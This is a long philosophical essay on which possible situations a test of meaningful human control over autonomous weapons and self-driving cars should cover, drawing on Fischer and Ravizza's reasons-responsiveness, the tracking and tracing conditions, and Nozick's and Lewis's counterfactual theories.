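# Which possible situations should a test of meaningful human control cover?

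## What is tested when we ask whether a system responds to human reasons?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an autonomous system that keeps some human morally responsible for what the system does. An autonomous system here is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a weapon that selects its own targets or a car that drives itself. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and researchers have since applied it to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and the screening of job applicants.

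Much of this work builds on a philosophical account on which a system is under meaningful human control only if it and the people around it would together respond to the relevant human reasons if circumstances were different. But circumstances can differ in endlessly many ways, and no machine or person responds well in all of them. The requirement is therefore indefinite until someone specifies which circumstances count, and two people who agree about everything a car does can still disagree about whether it meets the requirement.

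### A phrase from the weapons debate

In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Within weeks Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, replied with *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that requiring only "human control" excludes almost nothing, because some human always sets some parameters of a mission. The Ministry of Defence had already held, in a 2011 doctrine note, that an unmanned aircraft might lawfully fire based on its own sensors. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. Under this standard, the people planning and carrying out an attack must have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, a human must take a positive action to start the attack, and those people must answer for the outcome.

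The phrase spread more widely than the list. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

States have still not agreed on rules. In September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed to describe the weapons in question, roughly, as weapons and other components that together can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the combination that fits this description may change with the circumstances. Two months later the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to open treaty negotiations,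 according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They told the experts to draft an instrument over 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers can hardly design for meaningful human control without a theory of it, though diplomats can go on using the phrase without one. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers such a theory. It starts from cases in which people are present but not in control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but decides nothing. Someone else may have a large causal effect on an operation while badly misjudging what the machine can do.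 Both lack the kind of control that grounds moral responsibility. Philosophers of free will had already developed accounts of that control for ordinary human action.

The account they chose is guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism behind it (the process that produced the behaviour) is moderately reasons-responsive and her own. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it enables the person to recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and to act on them. It is her own if she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she is responsible for the result.

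Reasons-responsiveness has two parts, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe as being receptive to moral reasons in thought and reactive to them in action. Receptivity is recognising a reason, and reactivity is acting on it once recognised. A man with severe agoraphobia might see from his window that someone has collapsed in the street. He knows he could help at no serious risk and thinks he ought to, but he cannot get himself through the door. His receptivity is intact but his reactivity has failed, at least for reasons that require him to go outside. A neighbour who looks out at the same scene and sees no reason to help has a failure of receptivity. Drink can damage both capacities at once, which is why Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the drunk driver as their example of a person with less moral control than he should have.

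Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to machines by widening what counts as the mechanism that leads to an outcome. If a commander acts through a drone, the mechanism includes the drone, its interface, the training and the rules of engagement. They therefore judge the whole human-machine system, which includes the machine and its operators, designers, rules and surroundings. On their view, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a lane that cyclists never enter. The software does not have to understand why a cyclist's life matters, as long as the behaviour of the whole system varies with the reasons that people have.

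The first of their two conditions, tracking, adapts reasons-responsiveness. It requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would call off a strike if there were children at the target. The system has to detect any children there, and it has to stop if the commander's reasons, given their presence, weigh against continuing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

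The tracing condition adapts the requirement of ownership. The system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one human who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. A driver too drunk to control his car is still to blame for a crash, because the crash traces back to his choice to drink. With machines, the earlier choice may have been someone else's, such as an engineer's, an inspector's or a general's. The condition can fail even when everyone means well, if nobody both understands the system and expects to answer for it. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

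Both conditions are necessary, but a system can meet both and still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They count the tracking condition as satisfied, since the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as those are, and the commander is plainly culpable. One might question whether these are the *relevant* moral reasons, a qualification on which the theory depends heavily.

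The choice of situations matters mostly for tracking. It also matters for tracing, because understanding what a system can do partly means knowing what it would do in situations that have not come up.

### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose a self-driving car brakes in front of a child at a crossing, but only because it always brakes at that spot, perhaps due to an error in its map. It would have braked if the crossing had been empty, and it would have driven into the child if she had stood twenty metres further on. An observer at the kerb sees exactly what a well-built car would have done. The two cars differ only in what they would have done in other situations, and the tracking condition is about that difference.

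More observations help, but less than one might expect, because they may not vary in the respect that matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very accurately. It was sorting them by snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs but not the husky ones. A thousand more pictures of the same sort would not have changed its score, whereas a few pictures of huskies in snow would have exposed the problem. To know what to vary, a tester must already have some idea of which situations matter.

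Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar point in terms of risk. They say there is a control gap when the control an agent actually has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Such a gap can be latent, meaning that it exists but no accident has revealed it. A long and varied record is still evidence, often the best available, but the claim it supports is about situations outside that record.

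So the test has to cover what would happen in other situations. Philosophers describe these as possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, down to the weather and the position of every pedestrian, and it is "nearer" the less it differs from the actual world. Engineers usually speak of scenarios and specify only the features they mean to vary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the philosophers' vocabulary, with conditionals borrowed from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A classifier that tracked the right features would call a husky a husky "in a great variety of possible worlds", including snowy ones.

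Fischer and Ravizza consider other possible situations only to reveal a disposition that the actual mechanism has. They do not require that anyone be able to bring those situations about. The test is therefore less speculative than talk of other worlds can make it sound. Similarly, calling a glass fragile describes the glass as it is now, even though the description concerns what would happen if it fell.

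### Three choices in every test

Anyone who sets up such a test has to decide what to hold fixed, which situations to cover and what counts as passing. People often make these choices without noticing.

To find out what the car would have done with the child twenty metres further on, the tester moves the child and keeps the car the same. The tester also has to decide how much of the car and its surroundings to hold fixed. This surely includes the software, and perhaps also the alert driver, who would have braked in time if the car had not. The human-machine system may pass if the tester keeps the driver alert, but may fail if the tester lets the driver's attention vary along with the child's position. Deciding what counts as part of the mechanism is hard even when the agent is a human being.

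The test also needs a scenario set, the range of possible situations across which the tester judges the system's responsiveness. A child twenty metres further on presumably belongs in the set, and a child in the rain probably does too. It is less clear whether the set should include a child in fog so thick that the manufacturer tells owners not to use the automation.

Testers might set different standards for passing. One might require the car to stop in every situation in the set, another in nearly all of them, and a third might accept a car that slows down and hands over to the driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not exclude systems that work by probabilities, and they expect that in practice people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability. They also expect the demands to vary with the setting. For example, a service robot in healthcare should be more responsive to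 a user's distress than one in a shop.

Testers cannot sensibly set a pass mark until they have settled which scenarios to include. Suppose a car stops in all of 900 daylight situations but in only 50 of 100 night-time ones. Its overall success rate is 95 per cent, and a tester could raise that rate by adding more daylight situations.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their account leaves much to be specified. They write that "meaningful human control is context- and norm-dependent", and that it depends on which moral reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are, and "what qualify as a sufficient responsiveness to those reasons". An automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but it isn't expected to comply with the laws of armed conflict. Two people may accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether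 a given car meets it, because they disagree about the norms.

That admission also leaves the set of scenarios open. Under the design guideline in the same paper, a system must track the relevant reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions", and Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of a sufficiently broad range is no more specific. Both concern the number or spread of situations, without specifying which ones to include. We can be certain that a child's safety is a relevant reason, and that the car must respond to it reliably, and still not know whether the test should include the fog.

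Philosophers and engineers have proposed four main sets of situations for such a test. The first includes only situations close to the actual one, such as the same street on the same afternoon with the child a little to the left. The second covers the conditions under which the designers meant the system to work, such as road type, weather and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain (ODD), and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend it to a moral ODD, which also covers where the system ought to operate. The third includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that one can expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a driver might fall asleep because the car has never needed him to take over. The fourth includes distribution shift, a difference between the situations in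 a system's training data and those it encounters in use, as when a child wears a carnival costume unlike anything in the training images.

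## What stays fixed while the situation varies?

If a tester treats an alert driver as part of the system, every situation in the test includes one, so the test can't show what happens when the driver is asleep. Deciding what to hold fixed therefore rules out some situations before anyone considers whether to include others, such as fog, misuse or carnival costumes. Fischer and Ravizza also had to decide what to hold fixed about human beings.

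### Fischer and Ravizza's procedure

Cyr and Tognazzini summarise the procedure in *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*. The tester starts with something a person actually did and identifies the mechanism that produced the action. The tester then considers other situations in which the same kind of mechanism is at work and there is a sufficient reason to do otherwise, meaning one good enough to justify acting differently. In each situation, the tester checks whether the person recognises that reason and whether she acts differently because of it.

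The laws of nature stay fixed. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested the theory with the case of an agoraphobic man whose house catches fire, set in a possible world "with the same laws". Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discussed the case on those terms. A test of a machine would make little sense without this restriction. A car would stop in a shorter distance if the laws of nature made friction stronger, but we can't infer anything from that about anyone's control over it on an actual road.

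Hu, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, gives the example of Emma, who is playing a video game. To test whether she is responsive to reasons, we keep her ordinary way of making up her mind fixed and suppose that her best friend calls, needing a lift to the hospital. Emma responds to this reason if she would stop playing because her friend needs the lift, but not if she would ignore the call and stop only when the power failed, since she must do otherwise *for the reason in question*.

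Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The situations in which a person recognises reasons must form an understandable pattern, because Fischer and Ravizza think a person can recognise some reasons and miss others. Someone might see that breaking a promise counts against an action but be unable to see that causing pain does. They require only a single situation in which the person acts on a recognised reason.

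All these situations contain a reason to do something other than what the person actually did. The tracking condition also covers situations in which the original reason remains but other things have changed. If a car has just braked for a child, the tester has to find out whether it would have driven on if the crossing had been empty, and whether it would have braked for the same child in the rain. The mechanism has to stay the same throughout for the comparison to be informative.

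### A bystander who never acts

Hu retells a typical example of the kind Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones is deciding whether to cheat in an exam. Black, a neuroscientist, wants him to cheat and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to be honest, Black will use the chip to make him decide to cheat. Jones shows no such inclination and decides to cheat for a reason of his own, so Black does nothing.

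Many philosophers judge that Jones is responsible for cheating, although he could not have done anything else. A careless use of the procedure would suggest that he is not. If the tester gives Jones an excellent reason to be honest but leaves everything else in place, including Black, Jones wavers, the chip takes over, and he cheats. The same happens with every other reason the tester tries. Jones then seems unable to respond to reasons, but the tester has never seen what he would do if left to his own deliberation.

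Fischer and Ravizza answer that a different mechanism operates in those situations. Jones's ordinary practical reasoning led him to cheat, but in the situations where he wavers, the chip makes him cheat, so those situations do not belong in the test. The tester should take Black away and ask how Jones's own reasoning would have handled the same reason. They therefore apply the test to mechanisms rather than people, because although Jones could not have done otherwise, the process by which he decided could have led to a different decision. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) contains the underlying idea that factors that would have come into play only if a person had leaned another way "played no role whatever" in what he did.

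This exclusion is awkward to apply to machines, because an engineer's backup system has the same structure as Black's chip. A remote supervisor might watch a driverless car, ready to take over if it drifts out of its lane, but never have to. If the mechanism is the driving software, the situations in which she takes over are as irrelevant as those in which Black does, and the software has to keep the car in its lane without her help. If the mechanism is the whole human-machine system, she is part of it, and the tester should include her interventions. Frankfurt's example does not settle which is the right mechanism.

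*Actual Control* (Heering, 2020) quotes Michael McKenna, who sees a deep problem here for theories that hold the mechanism fixed. Cars and computers consist of smaller mechanisms, and engineers design some of these to shut down or give way to others in certain conditions. A computer that is about to lose power may suspend one program and give priority to another. If the tester requires the first program to keep running, the computer will seem much less responsive than it is.

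### When are two mechanisms of the same kind?

The treatment of Jones depends on the claim that Black's chip and Jones's reasoning are different kinds of mechanism. That claim is surely right, but Fischer and Ravizza have no rule that implies it. When Michael Bratman asked how they tell mechanisms apart, they replied, "We do not have a well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation." They rely on divisions that seem intuitive and natural, try to apply them consistently, and ask readers to judge the theory by how well it handles hard cases. They think it is fairly clear that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning whose crucial inputs someone has implanted.

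Heering supports the objection with a much less clear case. Razvan usually responds sensibly to evidence about whether a partner is faithful. But when his partner smiles at someone with a certain tilt of the head, he becomes so jealous that he can't recognize any sign of innocence, and he ends the relationship. The mechanism behind his decision could be his ordinary reasoning about relationships, which passes the test because it responds well in most situations, or his jealousy, which fails. Heering's intuition is that Razvan was not in control, so a defender of the theory will want to say that the mechanism was jealousy. Heering objects that the argument is circular if the defender picks jealousy *because* its unresponsiveness fits that verdict.

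Describing the mechanism more narrowly, as Razvan's reasoning about partners who smile in that particular way, only postpones the problem. Heering then imagines a second Razvan, who copes with such smiles unless the person receiving them has a moustache.

The same choice arises for a car that handles traffic well but misses pedestrians in fog. The mechanism responds properly in most situations if we describe it as the driving software, but in hardly any if we describe it as the driving software *as it works in fog*. A manufacturer and an accident investigator could each choose the description that suits them.

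Carl Ginet proposed that Fischer and Ravizza stop talking about mechanisms and ask instead about the agent as he actually was, with all the dispositions he had at the time. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) calls this suggestion subtle but worries that the difficulty will return, because someone still has to say what distinguishes the agent as he was from the agent as he would have been. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith* (2006), Fischer argues that a theory that relies on an unanalysed idea is incomplete but can still be illuminating. That defence concerns the distinction between moral education and indoctrination, but it applies here too.

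That reply is fair for a theory of human responsibility, where people already agree about most cases. It is less reassuring when the test is used to approve or reject a product, because few people have firm intuitions about whether two versions of an image-recognition network are the same kind of thing. Testers can at least avoid Heering's circle by writing down what they count as the mechanism before they see any results, although they still would not know which description was correct. They can also report the results for fog separately, so that a good average does not hide them.

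### Where does the system end?

Imagine a car whose software steers and brakes in town while an operator sits behind the wheel. One evening it drives over a crossing where nobody is waiting, while the operator reads a message on his phone. The street has lamps, the speed limit is 30 kilometres an hour, and the local rules allow the automation only on lit streets. Would the car have stopped if a woman in dark clothes had stepped off the kerb?

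If the tester holds only the software fixed, everything else can vary. The woman may step out on an unlit road, in front of a car with an alert operator, a sleeping one or nobody at all. This choice admits the most situations and makes the test hardest to pass, because an alert operator doesn't count in the system's favor. Once he touches the brake, a mechanism other than the software has taken over, as when Black's chip intervenes.

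If the tester adds an attentive operator to the fixed part, the test can include situations in which the software misses the woman and the operator brakes in time. It no longer includes situations in which the operator is on his phone, asleep or absent, so the system may well pass. But the system being tested is then not the one that was on the road that evening. Fischer and Ravizza start from the mechanism that actually operated, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise apply the tracking condition to "the system actually used". A designer might reasonably test with an attentive operator to find out whether the arrangement would work if the operator did his job.

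To hold fixed the operator as he actually was, the tester has to keep him distracted, either by freezing him with his eyes on the phone whatever happens around him, or by following Ginet and keeping the dispositions he had that evening, which might include looking up when an alarm sounds. If the software is unsure what it has detected and sounds an alarm, the frozen operator goes on reading, while the operator with his dispositions intact looks up and perhaps brakes. Ginet's method seems better because freezing the operator removes part of the responsiveness the tester is trying to measure. It is also the right choice for anyone who wants to know whether the car was under control that evening, because it makes the operator neither better nor worse than he was.

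The tester can also hold the street and its rules fixed. Then the lamps are lit in every situation and the woman never steps out of complete darkness. Fischer and Ravizza treat outside conditions similarly in two examples that Fischer discusses. In the first, John sees a child drowning and walks on, unaware that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached her. Fischer and Ravizza think he is not responsible for the child's not being saved, since he could not have saved her. In the second, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them only if John jumped in. Here Fischer and Ravizza keep the sharks penned, as they actually were, disregard the possible release, and conclude that John is responsible. Ginet sees no difference in responsibility between the two cases. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, a tester may keep the lamps lit in every situation because they were lit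 in the actual one.

Rules need more care than lamps because people can disobey them. If the tester holds only the written rule fixed, a cyclist can still turn up in a lane that is closed to cyclists. If the tester holds *obedience* to the rule fixed, the cyclist never appears. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example assumes that cyclists never enter the lane. A high kerb might justify that assumption, but a painted sign probably would not.

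There is also a limit to how much of the world can be included in the fixed mechanism, because whatever gives rise to the reason has to stay outside it. If the mechanism included the position of every pedestrian, no situation would remain in which the woman steps out, and the car would have nothing to respond to.

Yishai Cohen has argued against Fischer and Ravizza using the principle that a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. Cyr and Tognazzini find this plausible, since a person's capacity to decide does not seem to depend on anything happening across town. But a driverless car's responsiveness may well depend on a remote supervisor in an office across town. The principle still holds if the boundary is drawn so that "the agent" means the whole human-machine system, wherever its parts are.

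### Software updates and a test over time

Manufacturers can change a car's software after selling the car. If a company sends ten thousand cars a new version on Tuesday night to make them better at recognising people in dark clothes, is the fleet still running the same mechanism on Wednesday?

The question hardly matters for an accident on Monday. Monday's version was operating then, so the company cannot show that Monday's version was responsive by pointing to what Wednesday's version would have done.

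Whether the updated system counts as the same mechanism determines how much of the company's earlier evidence still applies. If every change to the code creates a new mechanism, the company has to start again each time, even when an engineer has only corrected the spelling of a street name. If the mechanism is "the company's driving system", all the old evidence still counts, including evidence about abilities that the update has damaged. It is more sensible to decide according to the reason under test. If that reason is the presence of pedestrians, the mechanism is the same as long as the update didn't change how the car responds to them. But the engineers may not know whether it did. In a trained network, a change intended to help the car detect people in dark clothing may also affect how it responds to prams. So the engineers have to run the old situations again on the new version before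 they can treat the two versions as one mechanism.

This comes close to Heering's circle, because it identifies mechanisms by their responses. It is harmless as long as testers use the comparison only to decide how far the old evidence still applies, and judge the new version by its own behavior.

A tester could also widen the system to include the engineers who write the updates. If the engineers hear about a near miss on Monday and correct the fault on Tuesday, the enlarged system has responded to a reason, though too late to change what happened on Monday. A tester can observe this kind of responsiveness only over time.

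Fischer and Ravizza's test considers how a mechanism behaves at one moment across many possible worlds. A rival account keeps the rest of their theory but considers only how the mechanism behaves in this world over a span of time, and in particular whether it responds to reasons sufficiently often. The rival account responds to a worry that Fischer and Ravizza's test requires too little to justify blaming or punishing someone. Under their test, a person who acts badly can count as having had the capacity to do better because the same mechanism does better in some other possible world.

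The idea suits fleets of cars fairly well, since a large fleet meets more pedestrians in a year than any human driver does in a lifetime. If pedestrians stepped out in front of the cars 2,000 times and the cars gave way 1,980 times, the success rate would be 99 per cent, calculated from actual encounters without imagining any possible worlds. But that figure describes a single mechanism only if the mechanism stayed the same throughout. If half the encounters came before a June update and included all twenty failures, 99 per cent would describe neither version, because the old one succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the new one every time.

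The over-time test also covers only the situations that happened to arise during the year, so its scenario set is determined by traffic rather than by the tester. If nobody crossed in thick fog, the count provides no evidence about fog. The test is most useful for common situations, where a count can replace speculation. Rare situations still require a simulation or a staged trial.

### Can situations that never happened matter?

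The over-time test will also appeal to anyone who finds it odd to judge an actual event by things that did not happen. Carolina Sartorio turns this worry into an objection to Fischer and Ravizza, using their own treatment of Frankfurt's examples. On that treatment, Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility because he played no part in what Jones did. But the situations in which Jones would have listened to a good reason played no part in it either, so it is not obvious why they should count if Black does not.

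Sartorio imagines two killers. Frank shoots his enemy for revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that the man had five dependent children. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for a similar reason, but would have done so regardless. The causes of the two killings seem alike, so if responsibility depends only on what actually led to an act, it is unclear how one man could be responsible and the other not. Hu restates the problem in terms of explanation. When a glass falls and does not break, its fragility seems irrelevant to what happened. Similarly, a capacity to respond to reasons that were absent seems to explain nothing about an act.

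Cyr and Tognazzini reply that this confuses evidence with explanation. What Frank would have done in other situations is a reason to believe that his actual mechanism is responsive, but it does not make the mechanism responsive. Instead, the nature of his mechanism explains why he would have held back. Fischer adds, in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, that a general capacity to respond is not enough, since the person's choice must actually come from the mechanism that has the capacity.

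Sartorio can still ask how the actual causes differ between the two men. Hu finds the difference in their states of mind. Frank believes that his enemy should die, but he would give up this belief if he learned about the children. Insensitive Frank would keep his belief whatever he learned, so it does not work as beliefs normally do, and it was among the causes when he pulled the trigger. Learning that Frank is responsive to reasons therefore means learning something about what led him to shoot. Sartorio's own solution is to count absences as causes, so that Frank shot partly because there were no dependent children. Hu objects that a person who spends the weekend at home would then do so partly because no brutal intruders have driven him out.

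The difference is often easier to find in machines. When a car brakes because of a map error, the command comes from the map, whereas in a well-built car it comes from detecting the child. Engineers may be able to see the source of the command in the logs. If they can't, a trial at an empty crossing will show it, and the result will apply to the car that actually braked.

Heering would remove possible worlds from the definition of responding to a reason. In his view, an act is a response if the reason explains it in the right way, so that the two don't match merely by accident. His example of an accidental match is a motor so badly broken that it explodes and throws the car forward when the driver presses the pedal. The motor moves the car, but not by working as a motor should. Similarly, a person or a system can have the capacity to respond to reasons, and do what there was reason to do,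 without exercising that capacity.

People have to decide whether to allow a car on the road before it has done anything that needs explaining, so they have only its dispositions to go on. They learn these by testing the car across many situations. But passing such a test does not establish why the car acts as it does in every later case. A car that brakes correctly for pedestrians in 98 out of 100 test situations may later stop in front of a pedestrian because it has mistaken a shadow for a lorry. To find that out, an investigator has to look at what set off the brakes.

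## Should the test keep to situations close to the actual one?

The narrowest answer is that the test should cover only situations slightly different from the actual one. An investigator who wants to know what made a car brake usually works this way, changing one thing at a time. She takes the pedestrian off the crossing, keeps the light, the road and the traffic as they were, and sees whether the car still stops. This restriction comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which tracking distinguishes knowing something from being right by luck.

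### Nozick's two conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a tennis match to explain Nozick's problem. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final leaves the room. While she is away, rain stops play and the BBC puts on last year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he is this year's champion. Later the real match resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but most of us would not say that she knows it.

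In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick held that a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If it were not true, she would not believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

The viewer does not meet the condition about falsehood, because if Federer had lost after the rain, she would have seen the same old pictures and drawn the same conclusion.

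The military version replaces the viewer with an officer who uses some method, M, to find out whether there are children at a target. M might be a drone's camera and the software that interprets its images. If there were no children and the officer used M, M would not report any. If there were children and she used M, M would report them. A sensor that reports children everywhere violates the first conditional, and one that never reports them violates the second. Both conditionals keep the method the same, just as Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed.

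Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same pattern to the officer's reasons. If the people at the target were young men carrying explosives, whom she could in principle attack lawfully, her reasons would be different, and the system's behaviour should change with them. They call this a dual-tracking relation.

The conditionals have to be of the "if it were" kind. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On that reading, "if there are children, M reports them" would be true of any sensor pointed at an empty field, even one that was switched off.

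### What makes a situation close?

On the standard account, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Nozick's condition about falsehood as requiring that, in close worlds where the belief is false, the person does not hold it. Failures in distant worlds don't matter, so if the day was clear, it can be true that the drone's camera would have reported children had they been there, even though it would have missed them in a sandstorm.

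David Lewis, whose 1973 book established this account, later ranked the considerations that make one world closer to ours than another. The most important is avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature. The second is maximizing the region of space and time in which the facts match ours exactly. The third is avoiding even small, local violations of law. Rough similarity to our world's facts counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

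By these criteria, the closest world with a child at the target is exactly like ours until shortly before the strike, when some small departure sends a child through the gate. After that, events follow the usual laws. A world in which different families had settled the village fifty years ago might also have a child at the gate, but it would be much further from ours because the two histories would have differed for fifty years.

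We can't measure closeness only by counting the facts that two worlds share. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give the example of Dan, who climbs the cliff El Capitan without slipping. In a second world he slips, and a local failure of gravity carries him to the top. In a third he slips and falls to his death. The two worlds in which Dan reaches the top may share many facts, but Coates and Swenson think the ordinary climb is closer to the fatal fall than to the gravity failure, because gravity works normally in both. They conclude that we must judge similarity as a whole, and admit that what counts as a trivial difference depends on the context.

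The word "closest" causes a further difficulty. If there really are children at the target and M really reports them, the closest world in which there are children is the actual one. The conditional "if there were children, M would report them" is then automatically true, even if M would have missed them had they been standing one step to the left. So a useful test has to cover a range of nearby worlds, and someone has to decide how far that range extends.

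There may be no satisfactory way to rank worlds by overall closeness. Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that Lewis's account runs into Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining several voters' rankings of three or more options into one ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that no single voter always decides the result. Much the same problem arises when the options are possible worlds and, instead of voters, respects of similarity such as weather, layout and timing each rank them. An engineer can avoid this problem by giving each difference a number and adding the numbers up, since Arrow's theorem concerns rankings and not amounts. But she then has to decide how many metres of displacement count as much as a millimetre of rain.

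### How far away may a success be?

Fischer (2021), in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, draws an analogy between his model of responsibility and Nozick's model of knowledge, since both concern the actual sequence of events. But for Nozick, a person lacks knowledge if she would be mistaken in even one close possible world, whereas Fischer and Ravizza need only one world, which may be remote, where the mechanism acts on a good reason to show that it can. Adding more worlds therefore makes Nozick's condition harder to meet and Fischer and Ravizza's easier.

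Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build the tracking condition from both theories and then require correct responses "in a great variety of possible worlds", which is stricter than either theory. Suppose a weapon always detects children but calls off its attack only when the radio link to its commander is clear, and the tester lets the quality of the link vary. On a day when the link is clear, the weapon passes a test limited to close worlds, because it would have called off the attack if children had been there. It fails a test over a great variety of worlds, since many of them contain hills, storms or jamming. On a day when the link is down, it fails the test of close worlds too. But it still meets Fischer and Ravizza's requirement for acting on reasons, because there is some world in which the link works.

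Taking "a great variety" to mean a variety of *nearby* worlds would reconcile these standards for an animal photographed on grass or on snow, since both are ordinary places to find one, but not for the weapon. A storm is very different from a calm day, and storms are among the conditions in which a commander would most want to know what the weapon will do.

### Marcia and Thomas

Coates and Swenson suggest a way to use distance from the actual world without setting a cutoff. They think a person is more responsible the closer the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which she responds to a sufficient reason to act differently.

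Their main example concerns two friends who fail to keep a promise to collect you from the airport. Marcia has been suffering from depression and could not get herself off the couch. Thomas knew he had promised, but one of his favourite films was on. Most people would blame Thomas more. Fischer and Ravizza's minimum requirement does not explain why, because both friends meet it. Marcia knows she ought to go, and both she and Thomas would leave home if there were a fire or if someone credible offered them a million dollars to go out for an hour.

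Marcia and Thomas differ in how much would have to change for them to go. Only something like a fire or a large sum of money would have got Marcia out of the door, while Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if there had been something duller on television. Coates and Swenson use this difference to explain the thought that keeping the promise was *harder* for Marcia. In their view, "harder" can mean that the world in which she responds is further from the actual one, and the causes pressing on her need not have been stronger.

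Someone might object that the nearby worlds in Thomas's case show very little about his respect for promises. If he goes to the airport only because the film has finished, he has lost a reason to stay rather than responded to a reason to go. Coates and Swenson could reply that he still goes because of his promise, which is enough to move him once the competing reason is weaker. Whether this is right depends on why he goes, which we can't tell just from how close that world is to the actual one.

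Coates and Swenson do not claim that distance explains every difference in blame. Suppose Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Each would have refrained if they had noticed a security camera, so the possible world in which each refrains is close. Coates and Swenson still hold Alexandra less responsible, because a 14-year-old recognises fewer moral reasons and grasps them less consistently.

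Coates and Swenson also have to deal with Frankfurt's bystander. If two people commit the same murder and only one of them has a bystander waiting, the closest world in which that person holds back is much further from the actual one, yet the two seem equally blameworthy. Coates and Swenson answer that only the chain of causes leading to the act should count towards similarity, and that the idle bystander is not part of that chain. So they too have to decide which differences matter before they can measure how far away a world is.

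Applied to machines, the proposal makes control a matter of degree. Two cars might both fail to brake for a man on a crossing. The first would have braked if he had been half a metre closer to the lamp, the second only if he had been wearing a reflective suit under floodlights. The human-machine system with the first car comes closer to responding as it should. If the proposal carries over, the people behind that car have more control over what it does, and are perhaps more responsible when it fails. This fits the way we treat Thomas, whom we blame more because he could so easily have done the right thing, though it may seem unfair to people who built the better car.

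### What a commander has to control

Robust tracking control is a rival definition that also uses Nozick's conditionals. It requires an outcome to follow an order, whereas the tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to follow moral reasons. A commander has this control over an outcome if there is an order he can give such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he did not.

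The phrase "in all relevantly similar situations" keeps the test from depending only on the single closest possible world. If a commander gave an order and a building blew up, the standard account of conditionals would automatically make it true that the building would blow up if he gave the order, even if the explosion was a coincidence. Robust tracking control requires the order to have the same result in other relevantly similar situations too.

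Suppose a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. He controlled whether that compound was bombed. Now suppose he orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a column of soldiers who were trying to surrender. He did not control whether those soldiers were bombed, because in many similar situations the same order would have led the weapon to attack someone else or nobody. But he did control whether the weapon was sent out, and therefore whether there was a risk of such a mistake.

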